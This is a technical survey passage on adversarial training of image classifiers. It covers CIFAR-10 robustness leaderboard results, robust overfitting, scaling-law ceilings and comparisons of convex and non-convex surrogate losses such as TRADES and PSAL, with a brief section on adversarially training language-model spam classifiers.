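By April 2026, the best robust accuracy on this test had reached 73.71%. The table shows some of the steps and lists, for each network, the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

| Training | Loss | WideResNet | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
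|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy on clean images | 28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 2017 | Adversarial cross-entropy | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | TRADES | 34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD with early stopping, 2020 | Adversarial cross-entropy | 34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Synthetic images, 2023 | TRADES | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
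| Smaller network, 2024 | TRADES | 82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Larger network, 2024 | TRADES | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Wang and colleagues trained the 2023 network on images from a generative model, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the same method in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, but chose the network size and the number of images more carefully. Their smaller network has 79 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the 2023 network, and was more robust for the same training compute because it trained on more images. Their larger network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million synthetic examples, including repeats, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones.

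*VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, is only 42.66%.

Robust accuracy also falls quickly as ε grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD had an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% at ε = 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is only 1.48 points above the 10% that a classifier would score at any radius by giving every image the same label.

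### How much of the gain came from the loss

On the leaderboard, TRADES is nine points ahead of the original PGD training with the same architecture. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter found that most of this lead came from stopping at the right time rather than from a better loss. The TRADES result came from a checkpoint saved soon after the first drop in the learning rate. When they also chose the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, its robust error under a 20-step attack was 42.3%, against the 43.4% reported for TRADES. With their own, slightly stronger attack, the robust error was 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

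Other pairs of leaderboard entries help to separate the loss from data and scale.

| Change | Kept the same | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modified divergence in the loss | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31% | 67.73% |
| Extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| ResNet-18 replaced by WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic images | 56.66% | 64.20% |

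The first pair compares the method of Wang and colleagues with *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024). The two results differ by 0.42 points, which is less than one standard error of either figure on the 10,000-image test set. The data comparison comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), and the size comparison from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Other training settings may differ within a pair, so these are not perfectly controlled ablations.

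Rice and colleagues tested extra data more cleanly, keeping plain adversarial cross-entropy and a ResNet-18 while adding 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. The lowest robust error reached during training was 46.7% without the extra images and 40.2% with them.

Changes to the loss probably account for only a few of the 30 points gained since 2017, and early stopping, larger networks and extra images for most of the rest. This split is uncertain because Bartoldson and colleagues did not repeat their largest run with plain adversarial cross-entropy, and TRADES might matter more at that scale.

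These gains also do not show that convexity helps, because all the losses in the first table build on cross-entropy and barely differ in shape. The second term of TRADES is not convex even for a linear model, so training the leading networks does not, strictly speaking, minimise a convex adversarial surrogate.

### From training loss to test loss

Training can lower its own loss without lowering the true robust error, because there are three gaps between them:

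- The adversarial loss on new images may be higher than on the training images.
- The robust error on new images may not follow the adversarial loss on those images.
- The attack used for testing may miss some mistakes, so the true robust error may be higher than the measured one.

Rice and colleagues studied the first gap. They ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with ten attack steps of size 2/255, and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. They also attacked the test images with PGD throughout training. The robust test error dipped just after the first drop in the learning rate and then rose until the end, while the adversarial training loss kept falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

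The same thing happened on other datasets. The table gives errors under PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, at the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error and at the end of training.

| Dataset | ε | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
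| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

(The final ImageNet figures are noisy. The robust error there had a standard deviation of nearly nine points over the last five epochs.)

On the first three datasets, the robust error rose by six to nine points while the clean error fell slightly, so clean accuracy did not reveal the robust overfitting. Attacking the training images would not have revealed it either, because the network kept becoming more robust on them. Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training differs in that PGD can detect it on the training images.

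In robust overfitting, the training loss was a poor estimate of the test loss. This is not evidence that cross-entropy is a bad surrogate, because the adversarial loss on the test images rose along with the robust error.

Early stopping avoids most of the damage. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint that was most robust on them. For a ResNet-18 this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost as good as the 46.7% they got by choosing the checkpoint on the test set itself. Other standard remedies worked less well when training ran to the end:

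- Masking random patches of the images gave a robust error of 48.8%.
- Blending pairs of images gave 49.1%.
- Penalising large weights gave 53.0% or 55.2%, depending on the penalty.

Smoother learning-rate schedules also led to overfitting. Wider networks had a lower robust error at both their best and final checkpoints, but the gap between the two remained.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is much milder at ε = 2/255 than at larger radii. Its cause is less clear. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found that removing the training examples with small adversarial losses eliminated it, while removing those with large losses did not. Cross-entropy never becomes flat, so training may keep fitting examples that the network already classifies robustly. If so,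 convexity is not the cause, since the hinge loss is convex and is zero for every example with a margin above 1.

Large synthetic datasets reduce the problem differently. In their scaling runs, Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network on almost every image only once. The network had little chance to memorise individual images, so its training loss should have stayed close to its loss on new synthetic images. But synthetic images differ from real ones, and a network can fit those differences too.

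### From test loss to robust error

Two studies tracked both the surrogate loss and the robust error on test images. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measured the adversarial cross-entropy with PGD and the robust error with AutoAttack. The loss and the error both began to rise shortly after the learning rate first dropped, 40% of the way through training.

Most of the rise in the loss came from images that the network already misclassified. Suppose a network misclassifies 45% of the images under attack, and the average loss on those images rises from 2 to 3. The test loss then rises by 0.45 with no change in the robust error. In these experiments, the direction of the test loss was a good guide to the direction of the robust error, but the size of its rise overstated the increase in that error.

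Bartoldson and colleagues give a numerical relation. They took networks trained on images from one generator, at the points where the networks had their lowest test loss, and fitted a straight line:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × test loss

Here the test loss is the TRADES loss, and accuracy is measured under 40 steps of PGD, which usually gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. A linear fit of accuracy against test loss has an R² of 0.98. A 0.1 reduction in test loss was associated with a gain in accuracy of about 7.5 percentage points.

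This is good evidence that the loss and the error fall together within one family of networks. But these networks all had similar architectures and the same training method, and choosing the points of lowest loss excluded any later overfitting. The line cannot hold below a loss of 0.34, where it gives an accuracy above 100%.

Neither study tests adversarial consistency, because the networks may be far from the lowest possible loss. Even the best network on the leaderboard has a robust error of at least 26.3%, so its adversarial cross-entropy on the test images is at least 0.18. The lowest possible loss is zero if CIFAR-10 is realizable at ε = 8/255, and unknown otherwise.

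### From measured to true robust error

A weak attack can make this gap large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a network with 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can miss mistakes too, especially when a defence adds unusual components. The second-ranked defence on RobustBench, MeanSparse, inserts an extra operation into the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. AutoAttack gives the modified network a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to the extra operation lowers this to 73.10%. For another defence, which adds a differential equation to the network, robust accuracy falls from 71.28% to 64.20%.

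For single networks trained adversarially without such components, stronger evaluations have made little difference. Where the leaderboard lists a stronger evaluation, it lowers robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Pan's CIFAR-10 networks had an average robust accuracy of 50.44% under a second strong set of attacks and 50.45% under AutoAttack.

For some networks, certificates can give a lower bound on robust accuracy that is close to the accuracy under attack. One certified network on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under attack and a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, so the true value on the test set lies between these figures. But this network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leading network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack, and no certificate comes close to covering that share of the test images at this radius, so the figure is only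 an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Agreement between attacks suggests that the bound is fairly tight, but attacks that rely on similar gradient information could all miss the same mistakes.

### Scaling laws and the estimated ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more compute could take the current method. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of different quality. Their main formula for the lowest test loss is

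test loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the part that no increase in N or D removes. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

The values of B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. For perfect images, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. For the best generator they used, E is about 0.56. With 366 million parameters and 500 million images of that quality, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70, made up as follows:

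| Source of the loss | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.06 |
| Limited number of images | 0.08 |
| Remaining loss, E | 0.56 |

Under the linear relationship between loss and accuracy, a loss of 0.70 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 74%, close to what the leading network achieved. The predicted accuracy rises to about 84% with unlimited compute and the same image quality, and to about 90% if the images are also perfect. Bartoldson and colleagues take 90% as the ceiling. A second formula, which models the effect of image quality differently, gives E = 0.52 for perfect images, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%.

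They estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Their best network used a little over 10²¹. Part of the computation comes from the attack, which makes each training step take about nine times as many operations as an ordinary one.

The ceiling is an extrapolation for one kind of network and one training method. Another architecture or loss could have a different ceiling, so we can't infer from it the lowest robust error that any classifier could attain. Under AutoAttack, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 56%, and later networks reached 26% on the same test. If these figures are roughly right, the 2017 network's robust error was at least 30 points above the lowest attainable.

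To see whether some errors are unavoidable, Bartoldson and colleagues compared the leading network with people. AutoAttack had found perturbations that fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified these perturbed images with an average accuracy of about 64%, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unperturbed versions. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would have been 90.46%.

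Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the perturbed images invalid, because they no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

The human figure is suggestively close to the 90% ceiling, but this may be partly a coincidence. The study had only three human participants, all of whom knew the dataset well. The attack targeted the network, so the test did not measure how well people resist perturbations designed to fool them. A classifier might also exceed human accuracy by recovering the original label from details that people overlook.

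The result weakens one argument that CIFAR-10 is realizable at this radius, namely that changes of size ε rarely confuse people. Perturbations that fool a robust network confuse people fairly often. The classes may still be separated, because a picture of a horse that the adversary has altered to look like a dog need not be within ε of any dog photograph that could occur in the data.

Later work has not tested the ceiling directly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. But the attacks were random perturbations, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, not searches for the worst input within ε, so the results provide little evidence about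 the robust error.

### Language models

In adversarial training of language models, the attacker changes tokens instead of pixels, and a log-loss on the model's output stands in for the attack success rate. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes experiments on spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The goal was to reduce the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens, to 10% or less while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. Larger models reached this target using a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute. No model reached it when trained against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens. The success rate was measured with 128 iterations of GCG, so a stronger attack could succeed more often.

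## Experiments that compare convex and non-convex losses

The theory predicts that, on some data, minimising an adversarially consistent loss can give a lower robust error than minimising any convex loss. Researchers have tested this with linear models and, less directly, with deep networks, by training the same model on the same data with each kind of loss. In most of these experiments, the losses also differ in ways other than consistency.

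### Linear models on synthetic data

Bao and colleagues compared the hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses on two synthetic two-dimensional datasets. In the first, twonorm, inputs labelled +1 follow a Gaussian distribution centred at (0.3, 0.3) with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, and inputs labelled −1 follow its mirror image centred at (−0.3, −0.3). The second, advnorm, has a standard deviation of 0.142 and some wrong labels, because every +1 input with 0 < x₁ + x₂ < 0.25 is relabelled −1. These inputs lie in a strip just on the +1 side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which is the best robust boundary according to Bao and colleagues.

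Each dataset has 500 training points and 500 test points. The model is f(x) = w·x + b, trained with 3,000 gradient steps of size 0.01, with (w, b) rescaled to length one after each step. Over 20 trials, the excess robust error tended to zero with the ramp and sigmoid losses on both datasets, but not with the logistic loss. The hinge loss came close to the best robust error on twonorm but not on advnorm.

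Bao and colleagues suggest that the hinge loss has trouble on advnorm because η(x) changes more gradually around 1/2 there, so more inputs near the boundary have ambiguous labels. In their example with ε = 0.1, 1.2% of the advnorm points lie within ε of the ramp classifier's boundary, compared with 10.4% for the hinge classifier, although the hinge classifier has the lower ordinary error.

The twonorm result cannot confirm the theory, although these results appear to support it. The two classes are mirror images and equally spread in every direction, so all four losses are lowest for the classifier with the largest average margin. Its weights point along the diagonal, which is also the best robust direction. The logistic loss therefore has the right minimiser on twonorm, and its failure must come from the optimisation or some other detail of the experiment.

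The comparison between the ramp and hinge losses has a different problem. With a shift of β to the right, the two losses are

ramp = min(1, max(0, (1 + β − α)/2))

hinge = max(0, 1 + β − α)

For margins between β − 1 and β + 1, the ramp is exactly half the hinge. Bao and colleagues list the risk of the best robust classifier under each loss:

| Loss | Twonorm | Advnorm |
|---|---|---|
| Robust 0/1 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
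| Ramp | 0.389 | 0.550 |
| Hinge | 0.778 | 1.100 |
| Sigmoid | 0.445 | 0.525 |
| Logistic | 0.590 | 0.750 |

On both datasets the ramp risk is half the hinge risk, so almost every margin must lie in the range where the two losses are proportional. Near the best classifier, their gradients therefore differ only by a factor of two. If the hinge loss moves training away from that classifier on advnorm, the ramp loss should move it in the same direction. The shapes of the losses near the best classifier can't explain the reported difference, but it may come from the steps, which are half as long with the ramp loss.

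The ramp loss was probably not calibrated in these runs either. Calibration requires a shift between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The best classifier has an average margin of about 0.42 on both datasets, so the hinge risks in the table imply shifts of about 0.2 on twonorm and 0.5 on advnorm, which are both below 1 − ε for any plausible ε.

In their plots of surrogate risk against robust error, Bao and colleagues measure excess surrogate risk relative to that of the best *robust* classifier, not the lowest possible surrogate risk. This excess can be negative if a classifier other than this one minimises the loss. If the excess levels off above zero, training has not reached the minimum, so the plateau isn't evidence of inconsistency.

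### Pairs of handwritten digits

In the same paper, Bao and colleagues also compared the four losses on real images. They took MNIST images of the digit 0 and one other digit, 7,000 of each, and used principal component analysis to reduce each image to two numbers. They trained linear models for 1,000 steps on four fifths of the images and tested them on the rest, with ε = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5 for all four losses. The table gives the average error over 50 trials for some of the nine digit pairs, followed by my averages over all nine.

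| Digits | Ramp | Hinge | Sigmoid | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3.4% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
| 0 and 2 | 11.1% | 10.9% | 13.3% | 28.1% |
| 0 and 5 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 34.0% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 7 | 6.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 30.2% |
| Average robust error, nine pairs | 10.3% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 28.6% |
| Average ordinary error, nine pairs | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 20.4% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the non-convex losses, especially the ramp, do better than the convex ones, but the averages do not divide so simply. The hinge loss is convex, yet it has a lower robust error than the sigmoid on seven of the nine pairs. The sigmoid is the only one of the four losses that is calibrated here, because the ramp's shift is again too small, but it came third on average, behind two uncalibrated losses.

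The ramp's lead over the hinge is small, and much of it comes from the pair of digits 0 and 1. Without that pair, the averages are 11.2% for the ramp and 11.8% for the hinge. With a shift of 0.5, the two losses are proportional for margins between −0.5 and 1.5. Below −0.5 the ramp is flat, so the digits that the classifier gets most badly wrong contribute no gradient, while under the hinge they still do. This difference, which is unrelated to calibration, probably explains at least part of the ramp's lead.

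The logistic loss is the outlier. Its robust error is 18.3 points higher than the ramp loss's, but most of that gap appears even without an adversary, as its ordinary error is 15.6 points higher.

### The effect of fixing the length of the weights

The logistic results may be poor because the weights have length 1. In ordinary logistic regression, the weights can grow until most correctly classified examples have a very small loss. Training then concentrates on the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. If the inputs have length at most 1, as the theory assumes, weights of length 1 keep most scores roughly between −1 and 1, where the logistic loss is not far from a straight line. The table gives the slope of each loss with a shift of 0.5.

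| Loss | Margin −1 | Margin 0 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Logistic | −0.82 | −0.62 | −0.38 |
| Ramp | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sigmoid | −0.15 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

When the length of the weights is restricted, the logistic loss gives a badly misclassified example only about twice as much influence as a confidently correct one. With weights of length 10, an example with a margin of −10 would have more than 10,000 times as much influence as one with a margin of 10. The restriction therefore removes much of what makes logistic regression work.

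The hinge loss is exactly linear over these scores, yet its average robust error is 17 points lower than that of the logistic loss. Near-linearity therefore doesn't explain the gap, and neither does convexity, because both losses are convex. The logistic results look more like a failure of optimisation than a property of the loss, so they are weak evidence against the logistic loss.

A fairer comparison would leave ‖w‖ unconstrained during training and minimise φ(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖), the exact adversarial loss for a linear model. Dividing (w, b) by ‖w‖ afterwards would not change the robust error.

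### Calibrated losses that fail

Awasthi and colleagues tested whether calibration is enough for consistency by training linear models on simulated points in the plane, and found that many calibrated losses are not consistent. They also used the simulations to check their realizability conditions, and report that an uncalibrated or inconsistent loss can lead to a bad classifier even when the lowest possible robust error is zero.

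In their corrigendum, Bao and colleagues reply that their calibrated losses appeared consistent on twonorm and advnorm, although neither dataset meets the sufficient condition of Awasthi and colleagues. The two sets of simulations are compatible, because apparent consistency on two distributions shows only that the condition is not necessary. Twonorm is an especially easy case, because all four losses have the same minimiser there.

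### PSAL

The main attempt to apply this theory to deep networks is PSAL ("principled smooth adversarial loss"). Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) derived it from the ρ-margin loss in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*.

For a problem with c classes, let Δ(x) be the list of the true class's leads over each of the c − 1 wrong classes. The starting point is the sum of the ρ-margin losses of these leads, taken at the worst x′ within ε. Awasthi and colleagues prove an H-consistency bound for this loss that holds for linear models and neural networks, provided ρ is suitable for the class. The derivation then goes as follows:

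1. Split the worst-case loss into the loss on the clean input and the increase that the adversary causes.
2. Bound the increase. The ρ-margin loss is never steeper than 1/ρ, so the increase is at most √(c − 1)/ρ times the Euclidean length of Δ(x′) − Δ(x).
3. Replace the ρ-margin loss on the clean input with a smooth upper bound, either log₂(1 + e^(−t/ρ)) or e^(−t/ρ), where t is the lead.

The result, with Φ for the smooth loss, is

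PSAL loss = sum of Φ(lead) over the wrong classes + ν · maximum of ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖₂

The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs, and the second penalises scores that change quickly near the data. This loss resembles TRADES but uses a distance between leads instead of a divergence between predictions. In the experiments, Awasthi and colleagues square the distance and search for the worst x′ with ten steps of PGD.

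The third step undoes the purpose of starting from a consistent loss, because both replacements are convex. Consider the two identical classes on a ball, where the classifiers fₙ have scores of ±1/n. As n grows, the penalty vanishes and the PSAL loss tends to Φ(0) = 1, the lowest attainable value, while the robust error stays at 100%. PSAL as trained is therefore not adversarially consistent. (The theory also allows the scores to be softmax probabilities. The loss is then bounded and no longer convex in the network's raw outputs, but a lead of zero is still best when two labels are equally likely, so the same example defeats it.)

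Awasthi and colleagues prove a guarantee for PSAL, but it compares PSAL's risk with the lowest adversarial *ρ-margin* risk. On the ball, the lowest PSAL risk is 1 and the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk is 0.5. Even at PSAL's minimum, the guarantee therefore allows a robust error 50 points above the lowest attainable, which is exactly the excess of fₙ.

The experiments also use values of ν that are too small for the derivation. Step 2 requires ν to be at least √(c − 1)/ρ. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where ρ = 1, this is 3, but the experiments use ν = 1. On CIFAR-100, where ρ = 0.3, it is about 33, but the experiments use 6. As a result, the PSAL loss may not be an upper bound on the loss it was derived from. For example, suppose the true class leads all nine others by 0.5 on a clean CIFAR-10 image, and the adversary can reduce every lead to zero. The worst-case ρ-margin loss is 9, but the PSAL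 loss with the squared distance is 8.4.

### An example against TRADES

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that TRADES can fail on realizable data where their approach succeeds. Their example uses linear models with weights of length one and ε = 0.1. After multiplying each input by its label, the common examples are at (0.994, −0.109) and the rare ones at (0, −0.109). The weights (0, −1) give every example a margin of 0.109, just above ε, so the robust error is zero. As the rare examples become rarer, the TRADES minimiser turns towards the common ones and leaves the rare ones with a margin of about 0.012, which is below ε.

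For these models the PSAL penalty is constant, so only the loss on the clean margin matters. The proof uses the ρ-margin loss, and with ρ = 0.109 its unique minimiser is the weights (0, −1). Training uses log₂(1 + e^(−t/ρ)) instead, which lacks this advantage. If 10% of the examples are rare, its minimiser with the same ρ gives them a margin of about 0.09, which is below ε, so the robust error is 10%.

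A small enough ρ would fix this, because dividing the margin by ρ has the same effect as making the weights longer. The example therefore depends as much on the fixed length of the weights as on the choice between TRADES and PSAL.

### PSAL on image datasets

Awasthi and colleagues compared PSAL with TRADES at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, using the same WideResNet architectures and no extra data. They took the TRADES settings from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained for 800 epochs, averaged the weights, and chose the checkpoint most robust to 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

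| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70-16 | TRADES | 85.34% | 57.90% | 57.05% |
| | PSAL | 86.63% | 59.01% | 57.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 34-20 | TRADES | 85.21% | 57.54% | 56.70% |
| | PSAL | 86.71% | 58.68% | 57.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | TRADES | 84.33% | 55.92% | 55.19% |
| | PSAL | 86.07% | 57.12% | 55.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 70-16 | TRADES | 60.56% | 31.39% | 29.93% |
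| | PSAL | 62.25% | 34.11% | 30.63% |
| SVHN, 34-20 | TRADES | 93.03% | 61.01% | 57.84% |
| | PSAL | 94.31% | 63.12% | 58.08% |

In every comparison, PSAL's clean accuracy is 1.3 to 1.7 points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.2 to 0.7 points higher, so it does not gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness.

The gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are small but probably real. Based on the spread between runs, they are about three times the standard error on CIFAR-10 and about seven times on CIFAR-100. On SVHN the gain is less than twice the standard error, and the test used only 5,000 images.

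On SVHN, PSAL's lead falls from 2.1 points under PGD to 0.2 under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 it falls from 2.7 to 0.7. So part of the lead under PGD comes from PSAL networks being harder for PGD to attack, not from greater robustness.

These experiments are good evidence that PSAL is a slightly better training loss than TRADES with these settings. They don't show that consistency is the reason, since the PSAL loss used in them is inconsistent. PSAL also differs from TRADES in how it treats the wrong classes, how it measures changes in the scores, and how it weights the two terms. Awasthi and colleagues used a different ρ, ν and Φ for CIFAR-100 than for the other datasets, and suggest choosing ρ by cross-validation.

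### Smoothing cross-entropy

The same smoothing works for cross-entropy, one of the "comp-sum" losses whose smooth adversarial versions appear in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*. In terms of the leads, cross-entropy is

log(1 + sum of e^(−lead) over the wrong classes)

Its slope with respect to each lead is minus the probability of that wrong class. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so cross-entropy can never rise by more than the distance the leads move:

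highest cross-entropy within ε ≤ clean cross-entropy + maximum of ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖₂

Here ν = 1 is enough for any number of classes, whereas PSAL's condition becomes stricter as classes are added. But the right-hand side is still convex in the leads, and on the ball it tends to its minimum of 0.693 along the sequence fₙ. The smoothed cross-entropy is therefore still inconsistent, though it may be easier to train on. If a network trained on it beats one trained on adversarial cross-entropy, the improvement must come from the smoothing or the weighting.

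### The cost of a bounded loss

A practical reason to replace the ρ-margin loss with a convex one is ease of optimisation. Awasthi and colleagues note that a smaller ρ brings the ρ-margin loss closer to the 0/1 loss and typically makes it harder to optimise. The main difficulty is that bounded losses are flat at large negative margins.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose gradient descent with very small steps acts directly on the margin of one example. The table gives the time needed to raise the margin to zero, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

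| Loss | Slope at −5 | Time from −5 | Time from −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 | 5 | 10 |
| Logistic | −0.99 | 6 | 11 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | −0.002 | 411 | about 59,900 |
| ρ-margin | 0 | Never | Never |

For the shifted sigmoid, the time needed to correct a mistake grows exponentially with its size. In a real network, examples share weights, so progress on one can correct another, and the delay may be shorter. But if every example in a batch has a negative worst margin, which could easily happen early in adversarial training, the ρ-margin loss gives no gradient. The problem persists later in training, since the TRADES and PSAL networks above still misclassify more than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack.

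The ρ-margin loss is also flat for margins above ρ, which stalls PGD on confidently classified images. The attack can avoid this by lowering the margin directly, as BETA does, but replacing the loss in this way does not help with the weight updates.

Ignoring badly misclassified examples can also help when their labels are wrong or when no classifier in H can get them right under attack. Training with a convex loss keeps adjusting the model to fit such examples. This probably explains the ramp loss's small lead over the hinge on the digits, and the better guarantee that Zou and colleagues proved for a bounded loss on noisy halfspaces. A bounded loss may therefore do better or worse than a convex one for reasons unrelated to consistency, depending on how many of the badly misclassified examples the model could eventually learn.

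### Isolating consistency

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of consistency. The ramp and hinge losses differ mainly in how they treat large mistakes, the logistic results on the digits include a large unexplained ordinary error, and PSAL and TRADES are both inconsistent.

A cleaner experiment would compare the unshifted sigmoid with the shifted one. Both are bounded and have the same shape, but only the shifted sigmoid is adversarially consistent. The shift also changes which examples influence training most, since the shifted sigmoid is steepest at a margin of τ. Trying several values of τ, including negative ones, would help separate this effect from that of consistency.

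The choice of data matters just as much. On realizable data both sigmoids minimise the robust error, so the theory predicts no difference between them if the classifier can be any function. If CIFAR-10 is realizable at ε = 8/255, even a perfectly controlled comparison on it could not show the advantage of a consistent loss. A better test would use synthetic data on which convex losses provably fail, such as the example with η equal to 1/4 on one side of zero and 3/4 on the other. With a network flexible enough to represent the bad classifiers, this test would show whether gradient descent ever finds them.
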